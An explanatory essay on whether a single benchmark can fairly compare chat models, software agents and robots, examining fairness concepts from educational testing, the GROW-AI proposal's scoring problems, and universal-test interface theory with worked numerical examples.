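# Can One Test Be Fair to Every Kind of AI System? Comparing Chat Models, Agents and Robots When the Scenarios Change

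## What would make one test fair to every kind of AI system?

A test of an AI system, often called a benchmark, puts the system in a set of situations and scores what it does. Most tests suit one kind of system, such as exam questions for a model that answers in text or a table of cups and blocks for a robot arm. A domain-general test is intended for any field of use, such as conversation, programming, factory work or household work. Some designers also want the test to be scenario-updatable, meaning that the criteria stay fixed while the concrete situations, or scenarios, may change from one kind of system to another and from year to year. GROW-AI, a proposal for assessing chat models, software agents and robots on common criteria, takes this approach. Whether such a test can be fair depends on how much the systems differ and on what "fair" means.

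### Four kinds of system

*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a framework for running robot tests, describes a controller by the observations it accepts, the actions it can take and the function that maps observations to actions. The same description works for software.

| | Receives | Can do | Pace | Cost of a failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Text, often images | Write a reply | One reply per turn | Computing time |
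| Software agent | Text and the results of its own tool calls | Search, edit files, book, send | Seconds to minutes per step | Computing time; on live accounts, a wrong booking or email |
| Industrial robot | Joint positions, sometimes camera or force readings | Move an arm or tool within a fixed work area | Many commands a second, in step with the production line | A stopped line, a broken part |
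| Humanoid | Cameras, balance and joint sensors, often spoken instructions | Walk, reach and handle objects in places built for people | Continuous, since it has to balance while it plans | A fall, with damage to the robot or to bystanders |

The two robots are embodied systems, which sense and act through a physical or simulated body, but the same model can be used in all four. A chat model is a large language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word from the text so far (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). When it is connected to tools, it becomes the core of a software agent. The software around the model is then called the harness. It assembles the prompts, runs the tools, manages the memory and determines when to stop.

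A language model can control a robot when connected to cameras and motors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. At each turn, the model received three camera views, the state of the robot and the number of steps left, and chose where one or both grippers should go next. Ordinary software converted each choice into joint commands at a rate of 25 a second. Other designs are faster, such as Helix, Figure AI's humanoid controller, in which a slow vision-language model steers a motion policy that runs 200 times a second.

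A score therefore applies to a combination of controller, body and interface. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) separates a system's controller from its body, and a test can evaluate the controller alone or both together. The interface, the channel through which a test presents a task and receives the answer or action, also matters. Leet and colleagues even count one robot with two different control interfaces as two embodiments.

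Slow trials and the risk of damage limit how much anyone can test a robot. Zhang and colleagues ran their main comparison in simulation because trials on real robots are slow and an unsafe action can halt testing. In their hardware tests, such actions damaged equipment. Leet and colleagues put software guards between the model and the robot, including one that limits how far the robot can move in a single action. Even with automated trials, testing each additional model on a set of four tasks, with 20 trials per task, took them three to eight hours, while a chat model can answer 80 questions in minutes.

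### One ability, four tests

One example is replanning, where an unexpected obstacle blocks a system's plan midway and the system has to find another way to the same goal. Here, the ability to replan is the construct, the property that the test's designers want to measure, as distinct from the test score.

A chat model has to be given the obstacle as text. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) includes a prompt that describes a two-jointed robot arm, gives the coordinates of a goal and the position and size of ten obstacles, leaves room for a record of earlier failed plans, and asks for a corrected plan with reasons. A scorer could check the reply using geometry, without moving an arm.

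For a software agent, the obstacle can be a tool that stops working. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools for jobs such as looking up the weather or booking a flight. Where several tools can do the same job, the fault attaches to whichever one the agent calls, so an agent cannot avoid it by luck, and every model gets the same faulty response. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when nothing broke and 27% when a tool failed permanently and returned an error message. In *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), functions from a pool of more than four thousand suddenly became unavailable. Every task remained solvable, but agents there also struggled to form backup plans.

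Many industrial robots repeat a stored motion and can fail when a part lies a few centimetres from its expected place. One of the controllers in *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) similarly replays the recorded actions of a demonstration, whatever happens around it. On a task with a bowl and a stove, it succeeded in 29 of 30 undisturbed runs, but in only 6 of 30 after a 5 cm push. A controller that made a new plan every 16 steps succeeded in 21 of 30 runs with a push, although the push came slightly later in those runs.

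A test for a humanoid robot might have someone pull a chair into its path while it carries a tray through a kitchen. The robot would have to see the chair, stay upright, keep clear of the person and choose another route. Parts of such a test exist for simpler robots. *LERa* (2025) gives a vision-language model a camera image, the action that failed, the original instruction and the current plan, and asks it to replan. The method succeeded in 15 of 18 trials.

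A test is reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it, and eighteen trials may be too few for that. A system that succeeds in 15 of 18 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 95%. Language models add variation because they usually pick each word partly at random. ToolMaze's fixed faults remove one source of chance, but robot tests have fewer trials, and more can change from one trial to the next.

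Validity is a separate matter. ETS, the American testing organisation, follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in defining it as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. Sonnet 4.6 fails nearly a quarter of ToolMaze's tasks even when every tool works, so when it fails after a fault, poor replanning may not be the cause. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report a recovery rate, which counts only runs in which the agent met the fault. Similarly, LIBERO-Disturb, a robot benchmark in *DiMuRe* (2026), records separately whether the disturbance took place, whether it had a physical effect and whether the robot finished the task, since an object can move without disrupting the robot's plan.

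### Three meanings of "fair"

Researchers in educational testing have argued about fairness for much longer than AI researchers have. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, list four views of fairness from the 2014 edition of the American testing standards: equitable treatment during the test, access to the construct, absence of measurement bias, and valid interpretation of scores. For AI systems, the last two can be combined because both concern whether a score means the same thing for everyone, which leaves three meanings of fairness.

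Equal procedure requires the same tasks, instructions, time and scoring for every system. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to software agents by using one host program that offers every agent the same pool of tools and returns all results in one format. Equal access requires that every system have the same chance to show its ability. Equal meaning requires that two systems with the same score have the same ability, even if they are different kinds of system. The statistical form of this condition is called measurement invariance.

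*Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) explains how giving everyone a test in the same way can deny some of them equal access to it. The usual defence of a standardised test, that its quirks average out over many items, holds only if those quirks favour different test-takers more or less at random. A printed arithmetic test puts a student with limited vision at a disadvantage on every item, so adding items does not help. The remedy is to deliberately vary how the task is presented, with large print, Braille or a reader, so that the arithmetic remains the hard part.

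The replanning test has the same problem in a worse form. Suppose all four systems get the text prompt. An industrial robot with sensors and a good motion planner may steer around objects all day, yet it has no way to take in a paragraph of English, and it scores zero on every item. Put a real crate in the way instead and the chat model scores zero. Both procedures are identical for everyone, and neither zero is evidence about replanning. (The replaying controller is a different case. It could have perfect access to the scene and would still fail, and it would deserve its low score.)

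The test could be adapted to each system, but an adaptation can remove part of what the test should measure. Mislevy and colleagues give the example of reading a passage aloud to test-takers, which is fine if the test measures how they use the information but spoils it if the test also measures their ability to decode print. In a replanning test, the equivalent of decoding print is noticing the obstacle, which a robot has to do by sight while a system given a text prompt is told the obstacle is there.

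ToolMaze gives some idea of how much noticing a fault affects the score. Sonnet 4.6 completed 27% of the tasks when a permanently broken tool returned an error message, and 6% when the tool instead returned a well-formed but wrong answer. Warning the model in the prompt about possible failures raised that 6% to about 25% and barely changed its score on undisturbed tasks. A designer has to decide whether noticing is part of replanning before anyone can say whether the chat version is a fair adaptation or an easier test.

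The same issue affects a published ranking. Zhang and colleagues gave their language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages, but the 40 pretrained robot policies on the same leaderboard had not received one. This is an advantage by the standard of equal procedure, though by the standard of equal access it may be no more than a general model needs when it has had no training for the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the systems had the same outcome measures but different input information.

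Even with good access, equal scores may not mean the same thing. Suppose an agent and a humanoid each recover in 60% of trials. The agent may have had six ways around the obstacle and the humanoid only one. ToolMaze's tasks have a known number of valid paths, from one per task at the simplest level to an average of six at the hardest, but there is no such count for a kitchen. Tests also define success differently. On ToolMaze's one-path tasks, an agent that meets a permanent fault succeeds by stopping gracefully. In the robot trials of Zhang and colleagues, a model that gives up ends the episode and gets no credit for it, so similar behaviour would earn opposite marks.

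### Why want a single test, and why change it?

Separate tests for separate systems look safer, but a single test would make systems easier to compare. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer wanted a benchmark for general AI so that researchers could compare the many algorithms they had developed, and he listed breadth and low cost among its seven ideal properties. Those two properties conflict once robots are included. A warehouse manager choosing between a fixed arm and a humanoid gets little help from two scores on unrelated scales. A regulator whose rules cover AI in general needs thresholds that mean the same thing for a chatbot and a robot.

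Scoring different kinds of AI system on a common scale also shows progress that a leaderboard limited to one kind would not include. On 42 simulated manipulation tasks, with 2,100 trials per model, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 22.48%, which put Astra ahead of all 40 robot policies.

Bieger and colleagues hold that no single test or battery can measure everything for all systems, and they call for a theory of tasks that would let evaluators construct a suitable test for each system and question. A scenario-updatable test partly addresses their objection, since it lets the tasks vary and fixes only the criteria. Its designers also need not claim to measure everything, because a sound measure of replanning alone would be useful.

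Scenarios would have to change even if there were only one kind of system. Ye and colleagues describe data contamination, in which test items were in a model's training data and the model may reproduce remembered answers, so its score overstates its ability. They also say that fast progress makes fixed benchmarks obsolete. Once most systems score near the maximum, a test no longer separates them. New uses also require new scenarios. Leet and colleagues expect models to move into new and less traditional physical tasks, for which researchers will have to build evaluations quickly.

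Building such a test raises three difficulties. The first is access to the task. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark that offers the same 37 tasks to several kinds of agent and to people, reports better results when the scene is drawn in text characters than when it is described in sentences. It also reports that a reasoning harness multiplied language models' scores by three to ten. The second difficulty is abstraction. "Finds another way when something blocks the plan" covers both a broken tool and a chair in a kitchen, but only because the phrase leaves out noticing, balance and speed, any of which may decide whether a particular system copes. The third is change over time. If next year's test replaces the chair with a closed door and scores rise by ten points, the robots may have improved or doors may be easier than chairs, and nobody can tell which without some way of linking the two versions.

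## What does a test built for all AI systems look like?

Alexandru Tugui's August 2025 proposal, GROW-AI (Growth and Realization of Autonomous Wisdom), runs into all three difficulties because it applies the same six criteria to software agents, language models, industrial robots and humanoids. Tugui presents the test as a successor to Alan Turing's Imitation Game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Turing wanted to find out whether a machine could think, and Tugui argues that the next step is for it to "grow up". His test is therefore meant to measure a kind of maturity, meaning how far a system has developed, physically and intellectually, and whether it keeps developing.

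Tugui says that the scenarios can change by type of system and over time. He also says that the games are abstract enough not to put any system at a disadvantage because of how it is built or the field it is used in.

### Six games and a journal

Each criterion has its own game with four parts, called arenas, which evaluators score separately. The games for the last three criteria illustrate this structure.

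| Criterion | Game | Arenas and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| C4, response to emotion | The Empathy Compass | Recognising states and intentions (0.30); responding appropriately (0.25); combining several channels in real time (0.25); reacting ethically (0.20) |
| C5, self-evaluation | Your Own Judge | Monitoring itself in real time (0.30); analysing failures afterwards (0.25); finding alternative strategies (0.20); applying a fix and rechecking it (0.25) |
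| C6, advanced autonomous wisdom | The Compass of Wisdom | Ethical reasoning in context (0.30); long-term planning (0.25); learning from experience (0.25); creative problem solving (0.20) |

A "game" here is more like a category of situation than something with a board and rules. In Your Own Judge, the system monitors its own work, notices when something drifts off course, explains why, proposes realistic alternatives, applies one, and confirms that the result is better and nothing else has got worse. The drift might be a slow rise in failed software tests for a programming agent, or a seam that gradually shifts a millimetre to the left for a welding robot. Both examples fit the description, but Tugui has not yet written the scenarios.

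The system records all its decisions and actions in a standard format, the AI Journal, which is the main source for the scores. In the Empathy Compass game, the system notes the emotional labels it used, its reasons for stepping in, any signals to stop and how the person's state changed afterwards. In Your Own Judge, it lists its alarms and thresholds, the alternatives with their predicted and actual results, and any changes to its code or equipment.

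A common journal is a reasonable idea when the systems' behaviour looks so different, but some systems can use it much more easily than others. A language model writes explanations fluently, including ones that have little to do with how it reached a decision. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripted routines or have a person steering them remotely. Such a robot can log joint positions and fault codes, but it has no reasons to write down. An engineer or a language model could write the entries for it, but the journal would then partly reflect the writer's skill.

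One way to reduce this problem is to judge the record by whether an outsider can use it. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a rubric for work that people produce with AI help, tests whether a competent third party could reconstruct how someone checked and stabilised the work. A robot's raw log might pass that test without any prose. GROW-AI requires more than a log because several of its arenas depend on the system's own justifications.

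### From arena scores to an index

Evaluators score each arena from 1 to 3, and a system needs at least ten evaluations by different evaluators. Averaging several opinions is sensible because, as a specialist says in *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), an article from the Dutch research organisation TNO, five experts may hold five views of what a good answer is.

Evaluating four arenas ten times in each of GROW-AI's six games produces 240 arena scores for each system. If every score for a robot needed its own trial, testing would take 9 to 24 hours at the pace Leet and colleagues reported for short automated tasks. GROW-AI's games would probably take much longer, because some require the system to learn from experience and apply the lessons.

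The score for a criterion is the weighted sum of its four arena scores. The pass mark is 2.4, which is 70% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. Another rule applies to arenas that score below 2.0, and a safety cap limits the score of a system that behaves unsafely, however well it does otherwise. The final result, the Grow Up Index, is the unweighted mean of the six criterion scores. Tugui interprets the index using maturity thresholds.

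The safety cap may not affect all systems equally. If it depends on physical harm, only embodied systems can trigger it, such as a humanoid that knocks someone over in a kitchen. The humanoid arguably deserves that extra scrutiny, but a chat model that never triggers the cap has not shown that it would be safe if it controlled a robot.

### Where the weights come from

Tugui, who created GROW-AI, set the test's weights himself. He names the Analytic Hierarchy Process as his method. In this technique, developed by Thomas Saaty, an expert compares components two at a time, judges how much more important one is than the other, and converts the comparisons into weights. Tugui chose the weights from a list of possible values and explained his choices in words. He gave recognising emotions 0.30 because a system that misreads a person may intervene in a risky way, and real-time monitoring 0.30 because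 prevention saves effort later.

These reasons are plausible, but they support an order of importance better than exact numbers. They don't clearly explain why the weights should be 0.30 and 0.25 rather than 0.40 and 0.20. All three criteria in the table, as well as C2, have one weight of 0.30, two of 0.25 and one of 0.20, so the formulas mostly show which arena Tugui ranks highest and which lowest.

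The choice among such similar weights makes little difference. With arena scores between 1 and 3, making the four weights equal changes a criterion score by at most 0.1, and reassigning the same weights to different arenas changes it by at most 0.2. A larger panel of experts might want very different weights, and a warehouse operator might put half the weight of C2 on not falling over.

Tugui acknowledges that his judgement may be biased. He calls the weights provisional and plans to revise them with test data and several experts from different fields. More experts would reduce the influence of one person's preferences. Test data would be of limited help, because arena scores alone cannot show which arena should count for more. Researchers would also need an outside measure of maturity that the weighted score should predict, and it is not obvious what measure would work for both a chatbot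 and a welding arm.

### A gravity test for a system without a body

C2 is the hardest case for the claim that the test disadvantages no system. Its formula is:

C2 = 0.30 GRV + 0.25 ENP + 0.20 ENI + 0.25 MIX

GRV, which tests stability under gravity, and ENP are physical arenas. A system without a body can take ENI and at least part of MIX. The physical arenas make up 55% of the weight.

In an invented example, a chat model scores 2.8 on ENI and 2.6 on MIX, and a humanoid scores 2.3 on GRV, 2.3 on ENP, 2.4 on ENI and 2.4 on MIX. The humanoid's result is 0.69 + 0.575 + 0.48 + 0.60, or about 2.35, so it narrowly fails. The chat model gets 0.56 from ENI and 0.65 from MIX, a total of 1.21. Its final score depends on how the evaluators treat the two arenas it cannot enter.

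They could give it the minimum score of 1 in both, which adds 0.55 and brings the total to 1.76. They could instead drop the two arenas and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, which gives a total of 2.69 (1.21 divided by 0.45). Or they could write virtual substitutes, such as a simulated body to balance or questions about whether a stack of crates will topple. If the chat model scored 2.5 on both substitutes, its total would be about 2.59.

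| Treatment of GRV and ENP | Chat model | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score of 1 for a system without a body | 1.76, fails | 2.35, fails |
| Dropped for a system without a body | 2.69, passes | 2.35, fails |
| Virtual substitutes for a system without a body | 2.59, passes | 2.35, fails |
| Dropped for both systems | 2.69, passes | 2.40, passes |

The chat model's answers on ENI and MIX are the same in every row, but its score varies by 0.93, several times the largest effect of rearranging Tugui's weights. The humanoid is well ahead with the minimum score, but the chat model is ahead under every other rule. The last row is the most awkward for the test, because the humanoid's score rises to exactly 2.4 and it passes if the evaluators drop the physical arenas for both systems. It fails under the other rules only because it has a body, so the evaluators also score it in the physical arenas.

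The minimum score keeps the procedure equal, since every system faces the same four arenas, but it makes C2 impossible for a chat model, which would reach only 1.90 even with perfect scores of 3 on ENI and MIX. Tugui's claim is therefore false under this rule. Dropping the arenas makes the test accessible to the chat model, but its score of 2.69 then does not cover gravity, while the humanoid's 2.35 mostly reflects physical performance. The two scores therefore don't measure the same ability, even though they use the same scale.

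Virtual substitutes look like the best compromise, and they are closest to Tugui's idea of adapting scenarios to each type of system. The Tong test, another proposal for assessing general AI, also relies on a simulated world. But predicting that a stack of crates will fall takes different skills from staying upright while carrying one. The substitutes would also have to be as hard as the physical versions. The chat model passes C2 once it averages about 2.17 on them, so an evaluator who writes slightly easy questions could decide the result. A fair comparison would require linking, a statistical method for relating scores on different versions of a test.

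The example is probably generous to the chat model, since MIX may have a physical part too, as its name suggests. It also states the humanoid's score too precisely. If the ten evaluators' scores for each arena have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the humanoid's C2 score is between about 0.08 and 0.16, depending on whether an evaluator who is strict in one arena is strict in all of them. The humanoid missed the pass mark by 0.055, so a different ten evaluators could easily have passed it. More evaluators would reduce that error but not the 0.93 gap, which comes from the rule.

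Other criteria create similar problems for other systems. A welding arm behind a safety fence has no one to comfort, so all four arenas of the Empathy Compass may not apply. Rescaling the weights cannot help in that case because none remain. In Your Own Judge, a system should apply improvements to itself and log the differences in its code or equipment, but a chat model in ordinary use cannot do this.

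Averaging the six criteria shrinks the 0.93 gap in C2 to about 0.16 in the Grow Up Index. If the chat model scored 2.6 on each of the other five criteria, its index would be 2.46 with the minimum scores in C2 and about 2.61 with the arenas dropped. A reader who saw only the index would not know that one of these figures includes a failed criterion.

A different average would not necessarily help. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten axes, including embodiment, with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores together and so penalises a low one more heavily. On GROW-AI's scale, this would lower the index only from 2.46 to 2.44, because no score can fall below 1. On a scale that started at zero, a zero for embodiment would reduce the index to zero. Reporting the criteria separately would avoid both problems, much as the OECD's AI Capability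 Indicators describe levels in nine domains, including manipulation and robotic intelligence.

### Two readings of the 2.0 rule

Tugui's sentence about arenas below 2.0 is ambiguous. It could mean that scoring below 2.0 in one arena is enough to fail the criterion, whatever the weighted score, or, more loosely, that a low arena score is a weakness that strong results elsewhere can offset.

In the C2 example, the chat model with two minimum scores fails on both readings because its score of 1.76 is below the pass mark. The humanoid also fails on both, with no arena score below 2.3. If the physical arenas are dropped, the chat model passes on both readings, as long as evaluators do not treat a missing score as a low one. The readings give different results when scores on the virtual substitutes are uneven. If the chat model scored 1.9 on the virtual GRV and 2.5 on the virtual ENP, its total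 would be 2.405, and it would pass on the looser reading but fail on the strict one.

The choice matters even more for ethics. In the Compass of Wisdom, a system with the lowest possible score for ethical reasoning and perfect scores in the other three arenas gets exactly 2.4. In the Empathy Compass, a system with the lowest score for ethical reaction and perfect scores elsewhere gets 2.6. On the looser reading, both systems pass unless the safety cap stops them. That seems a poor result for a test of wisdom and is a good reason to prefer the strict reading. However, the strict reading is harsher on systems without a body, because they automatically fail if they get the minimum score in an arena that doesn't apply to them.

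A short addition to GROW-AI's rules would settle the matter. *AI to Learn 2.0* scores seven dimensions from 0 to 4 and marks some as gates, which are minimum conditions that strength elsewhere cannot offset. It treats protection of information as a gate, but not the audit trail. GROW-AI could likewise label each arena as a gate, not a gate, or not applicable to a given type of system.

### An untested draft

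Tugui acknowledges much of this, describing the paper as a draft with a conceptual and methodological role, not yet an empirical validation. But his abstract presents comparable assessment across robots, agents and language models as a result. A trial would have to establish that comparability, and the paper does not report one. A small first trial could test a few systems of each type on two or three versions of C2, with separate groups of evaluators scoring the same recordings. It would at least show how often evaluators agree and how much the scores depend on the version.

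He also accepts that embodiment calls for different approaches and more rounds of testing. In the next paragraph, he says that the games' abstraction ensures that no system is at a disadvantage. The two statements are compatible only if the later work on embodiment succeeds. Somebody still has to decide what "stability under gravity" means for a chatbot, and in the example that decision determined which systems passed.

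Tugui concedes that changing the scenarios may limit their quality. He plans a reference framework for all six games, with pattern scenarios that evaluators could adapt, and guidelines for the evaluators. He also wants to check the final test against regulations such as the EU's AI Act. A pattern scenario for C2 could specify which features must stay the same across versions, such as the size of a disturbance and the time allowed for recovery. It would also need to state what happens when a system cannot take part.

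Updating the scenarios over time is a particular problem for a test of growth, because a switch to easier scenarios would look the same as growth in the robot.

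## Can one task be put to systems that see, act and run at different speeds?

GROW-AI lets evaluators write a different version of a game for each type of system, but Tugui has yet to specify how far a version may depart from the original. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) proposes a stricter rule for what it calls a universal test, which should work for any kind of subject. The task must be exactly the same for everyone, and only the interface may change. This work belongs to universal psychometrics, which *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) defines as the general evaluation of the cognitive abilities of any kind of subject, including humans, animals and machines.

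One of their examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a spoken test, however well she could think. Psychologists who study animals face the same problem and spend much of their effort finding a cage, touch screen or reward that gets a particular species to attempt the task at all.

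Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want test designers to define the ability first, as a set of abstract tasks with a scoring rule, and only then think about interfaces. For replanning, the abstract task could be a network of points joined by routes, one of which closes halfway through the task, with a score for still reaching the goal. A chat model could get the network as a list, a software agent as a set of tools that lead from one to another, and a robot as corridors on a floor.

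### When is an interface fair?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that a fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. One way to define this mathematically is as a bijection, or one-to-one correspondence. Each state of the task has exactly one representation in the interface, and each representation stands for exactly one state, so someone who knows the correspondence could convert between them without losing information. For example, a maze drawn on a screen corresponds in this way to a complete list of its open passages.

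A camera image and a sentence describing the same scene usually do not give a system the same information. Thousands of different scenes fit the sentence "a chair blocks the path to the table", which does not give the width of the gap beside the chair. That missing detail makes the task harder for a system that receives only the sentence, but the task is also easier in one respect because the system does not have to recognise the chair.

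Even a bijection between two versions of a task can be unfair, because one version may take much more effort to solve. The number 91 and the product 7 × 13 determine each other, so replacing one with the other loses no information. But if the task is to find the factors, the second version already states the answer. An encrypted map is also a one-to-one copy of the original, but a system would have to break the code before it could plan a route.

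Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the mapping needs further constraints because a bijection can require computation. One obvious constraint is that the conversion should be easy, but what is easy depends on the system. A vision model can turn a photograph into a list of objects in moments, while a text-only model cannot do it at all. Even a straightforward conversion can affect scores. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo show one exercise as a raw string of characters and as a row of coloured cells, and expect people to score much better with the cells. The *Agentick* results with drawn and described scenes suggest that format also affects how well software performs.

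Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish working time, the time a subject has to answer, from exposition time, the time the information stays visible. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could note where the numbers 1 to 9 were on a screen after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one in that time. A test with that exposure would make most people look incapable of a task they could do easily with a few more seconds. The signal's resolution, or level of detail, can also be too coarse or too fine for a subject to see the pattern.

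If speed is part of the ability being tested, as in a test of reaction time, the designer should not adjust for differences in speed. Otherwise, the designer should set a pace that suits the system. This is easy with a chat model and possible in a simulator, which can pause while a slow controller computes its next move. Physical events, such as a tray sliding off a robot's hand, can't be paused.

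### Giving each system its best interface

Since many interfaces may be fair, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo take the one with which the subject scores highest:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim as τ → ∞ of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The subject, such as a chat model or a robot |
| M | The class of tasks that defines the ability, with a probability or difficulty for each task |
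| θ | One configuration, meaning a particular choice of timing and resolution |
| Θ | The set of all configurations that the test allows |
| τ | The time spent testing |
| Υ(π, M, θ, τ) | The subject's score on the whole class of tasks, in configuration θ, after testing time τ |
| U | The subject's final score |

The evaluator first tests the subject in one configuration, for longer and longer, until the score settles at a stable value, which is the limit inside the brackets. The evaluator then repeats this for every allowed configuration and keeps the highest value. Because Υ covers the whole class of tasks, a subject cannot switch to a different configuration for each task.

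Nobody can test for an infinite time, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also give an adaptive procedure that approximates the formula:

1. Start with an empty record.
2. Choose a task, a configuration and a length of time, using the record so far.
3. Test the subject and note the result.
4. Add all of this to the record and return to step 2.

After a poor result, the evaluator can try an easier task or change the configuration, while after a good one it makes sense to keep the configuration and try a harder task. The formula covers timing and resolution within one medium, such as a screen, but the evaluator can also use the procedure to search across media.

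In an invented example, a language model and a robot with a camera take the same replanning tasks by text and by image.

| | Language model | Robot with a camera | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90 | 20 | Language model |
| Image only | 55 | 70 | Robot |
| Best interface for each | 90 | 70 | Language model |

Each fixed interface gives a different winner. Taking each system's maximum score across formats gives 90 against 70. This avoids relying on the designer's preferred format, but the result still depends on which formats the designer allows. If replanning includes noticing the obstacle, a text version that mentions the obstacle is unfair and must be removed from Θ, and the robot then wins by 70 to 55.

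The maximum is also only one possible summary. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) defines best-case, worst-case and average-case scores over a set of tasks, and the same scores can be computed over a set of interfaces. In this example, the language model's worst score is 55 against 20 and its average is 72.5 against 45, so it leads on all three. But a factory manager who plans to connect the system to a camera should look at the image scores instead of these summaries.

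### What the search for an interface costs

The highest of several measured scores tends to overstate a system's ability, because it is likely to be one that chance has raised. Suppose a robot's true score is 70 with each of ten interfaces, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 7.7 points, too high. With two interfaces the average excess is 2.8 points, and with a hundred it is 12.5.

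An error of 5 percentage points is optimistic for a robot, because if the robot truly succeeds 70% of the time, evaluators need about 84 trials per interface to get the error that low. With 20 trials per interface, the best score from ten interfaces would overstate the robot's success rate by about 15 points. Trying ten interfaces for one system and only one for another is therefore unfair, because the extra attempts inflate the first system's best score.

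The formula avoids this problem by taking the limit, which removes the error, before comparing interfaces. In practice, evaluators can choose the interface with one set of trials and report the score from a fresh set. At the pace Leet and colleagues reported for 80 short robot trials, trying ten interfaces would take 30 to 80 hours for each model, not counting the fresh trials.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo worry more about the opposite error, underestimating the subject's ability. A search that stops early may miss the interface that suits the subject, and evaluators can never prove that no better interface exists. They also warn that a very long search may train the subject and so raise its score. They propose resetting artificial systems between rounds, which is impossible with people. For an agent, evaluators would have to clear its saved memory as well as start a new conversation.

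They also mention that people overestimate the intelligence of machines that look human. That could help a humanoid in a test like GROW-AI, where human evaluators assign the scores.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the evaluator already knows. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe five levels of universality. At level 1, the evaluator knows the right configuration, the medium, what the subject finds rewarding and which subject to test. At level 2, the configuration is unknown. At level 3, the medium is also unknown, and at level 4, so is the reward system. At level 5, the evaluator has not identified the subject either, as in a search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They expect reliability, efficiency and probably validity to fall as the evaluator knows less. They consider a fully universal test, which would cover all possible subjects in the physical world in a reasonable time,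 "just a theoretical idea".

Chat models, agents and robots are much easier cases because they come with documentation. An evaluator usually knows which inputs they accept and can often state the goal in the instructions, so most of the work is at level 1 or 2. With a scripted industrial robot, however, the evaluator knows everything about the interface but can only set a new goal by having an engineer reprogram the robot, so the score partly measures the engineer's work.

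### Twenty people and a learning program

Insa Cabrera's Spanish master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), tested an early prototype of this approach by giving the same exercises to 20 people and to Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates its estimates as it goes.

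Each exercise took place in a small network of cells. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved around it in a repeating pattern, Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. The rewards disappeared almost at once, so a subject could do well only by working out where Good would go next and moving to the same cell. The score was the average reward per move, on a scale from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, with 350 moves in total.

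The people saw coloured squares, with neutral symbols for the characters and arrows for the rewards. Insa Cabrera avoided symbols with an obvious meaning, such as a skull for Evil, because they would have given information away. He also hid the running total because seeing it might have discouraged some people and spurred on others. Q-learning received a string such as 101|000|010, which recorded who was in each cell. The people and the algorithm both had information about the whole network.

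The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, with standard deviations of 0.150 and 0.122. The difference was not significant in an analysis of variance (F = 0.461, P = 0.506). The F value implies a 95% confidence interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so the two may still differ, but a large human advantage is unlikely on these exercises.

The people came from a university department, so Insa Cabrera expected them to be above average, and nobody believes that Q-learning is as intelligent as they are. Several features of the test may explain the result:

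- Most of the people said that they did not understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through.
- Many found the cell colours distracting. The human interface was therefore probably not the best one available, and Insa Cabrera did not search for a better one as the formula would require.
- He had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of its settings in 1,000 sessions each, using random environments. The people had no comparable preparation.
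- The method for generating exercises strongly favoured simple ones. Good and Evil did not react to the subject, and little from one exercise helped with the next, so people had few chances to use social skills or earlier knowledge.

Insa Cabrera put most weight on the last of these. He concluded that people and machines can take exactly the same test if only the interface is adjusted, but that this test could not place them on one scale. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that the prototype, unlike the original design, was not adaptive. In their view, the results show only that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly", not that it fails to be universal.

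This seems right, but it depends on everybody agreeing in advance which competitor should win. There is no such agreement about a chat model and a humanoid robot. If they scored 0.237 and 0.259 on a replanning test, evaluators could not tell whether the two systems were about equally good or the test had missed a difference between them.

Human IQ tests have already misled people in this way. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) describe a program they wrote that did quite well on standard tests. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) call it an elementary program and report that it had only about 960 lines of code. The program could take in the questions and give answers, but its score did not mean what it would have meant for a person, and no improvement to the interface could have fixed that.

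### Weighting every possible task

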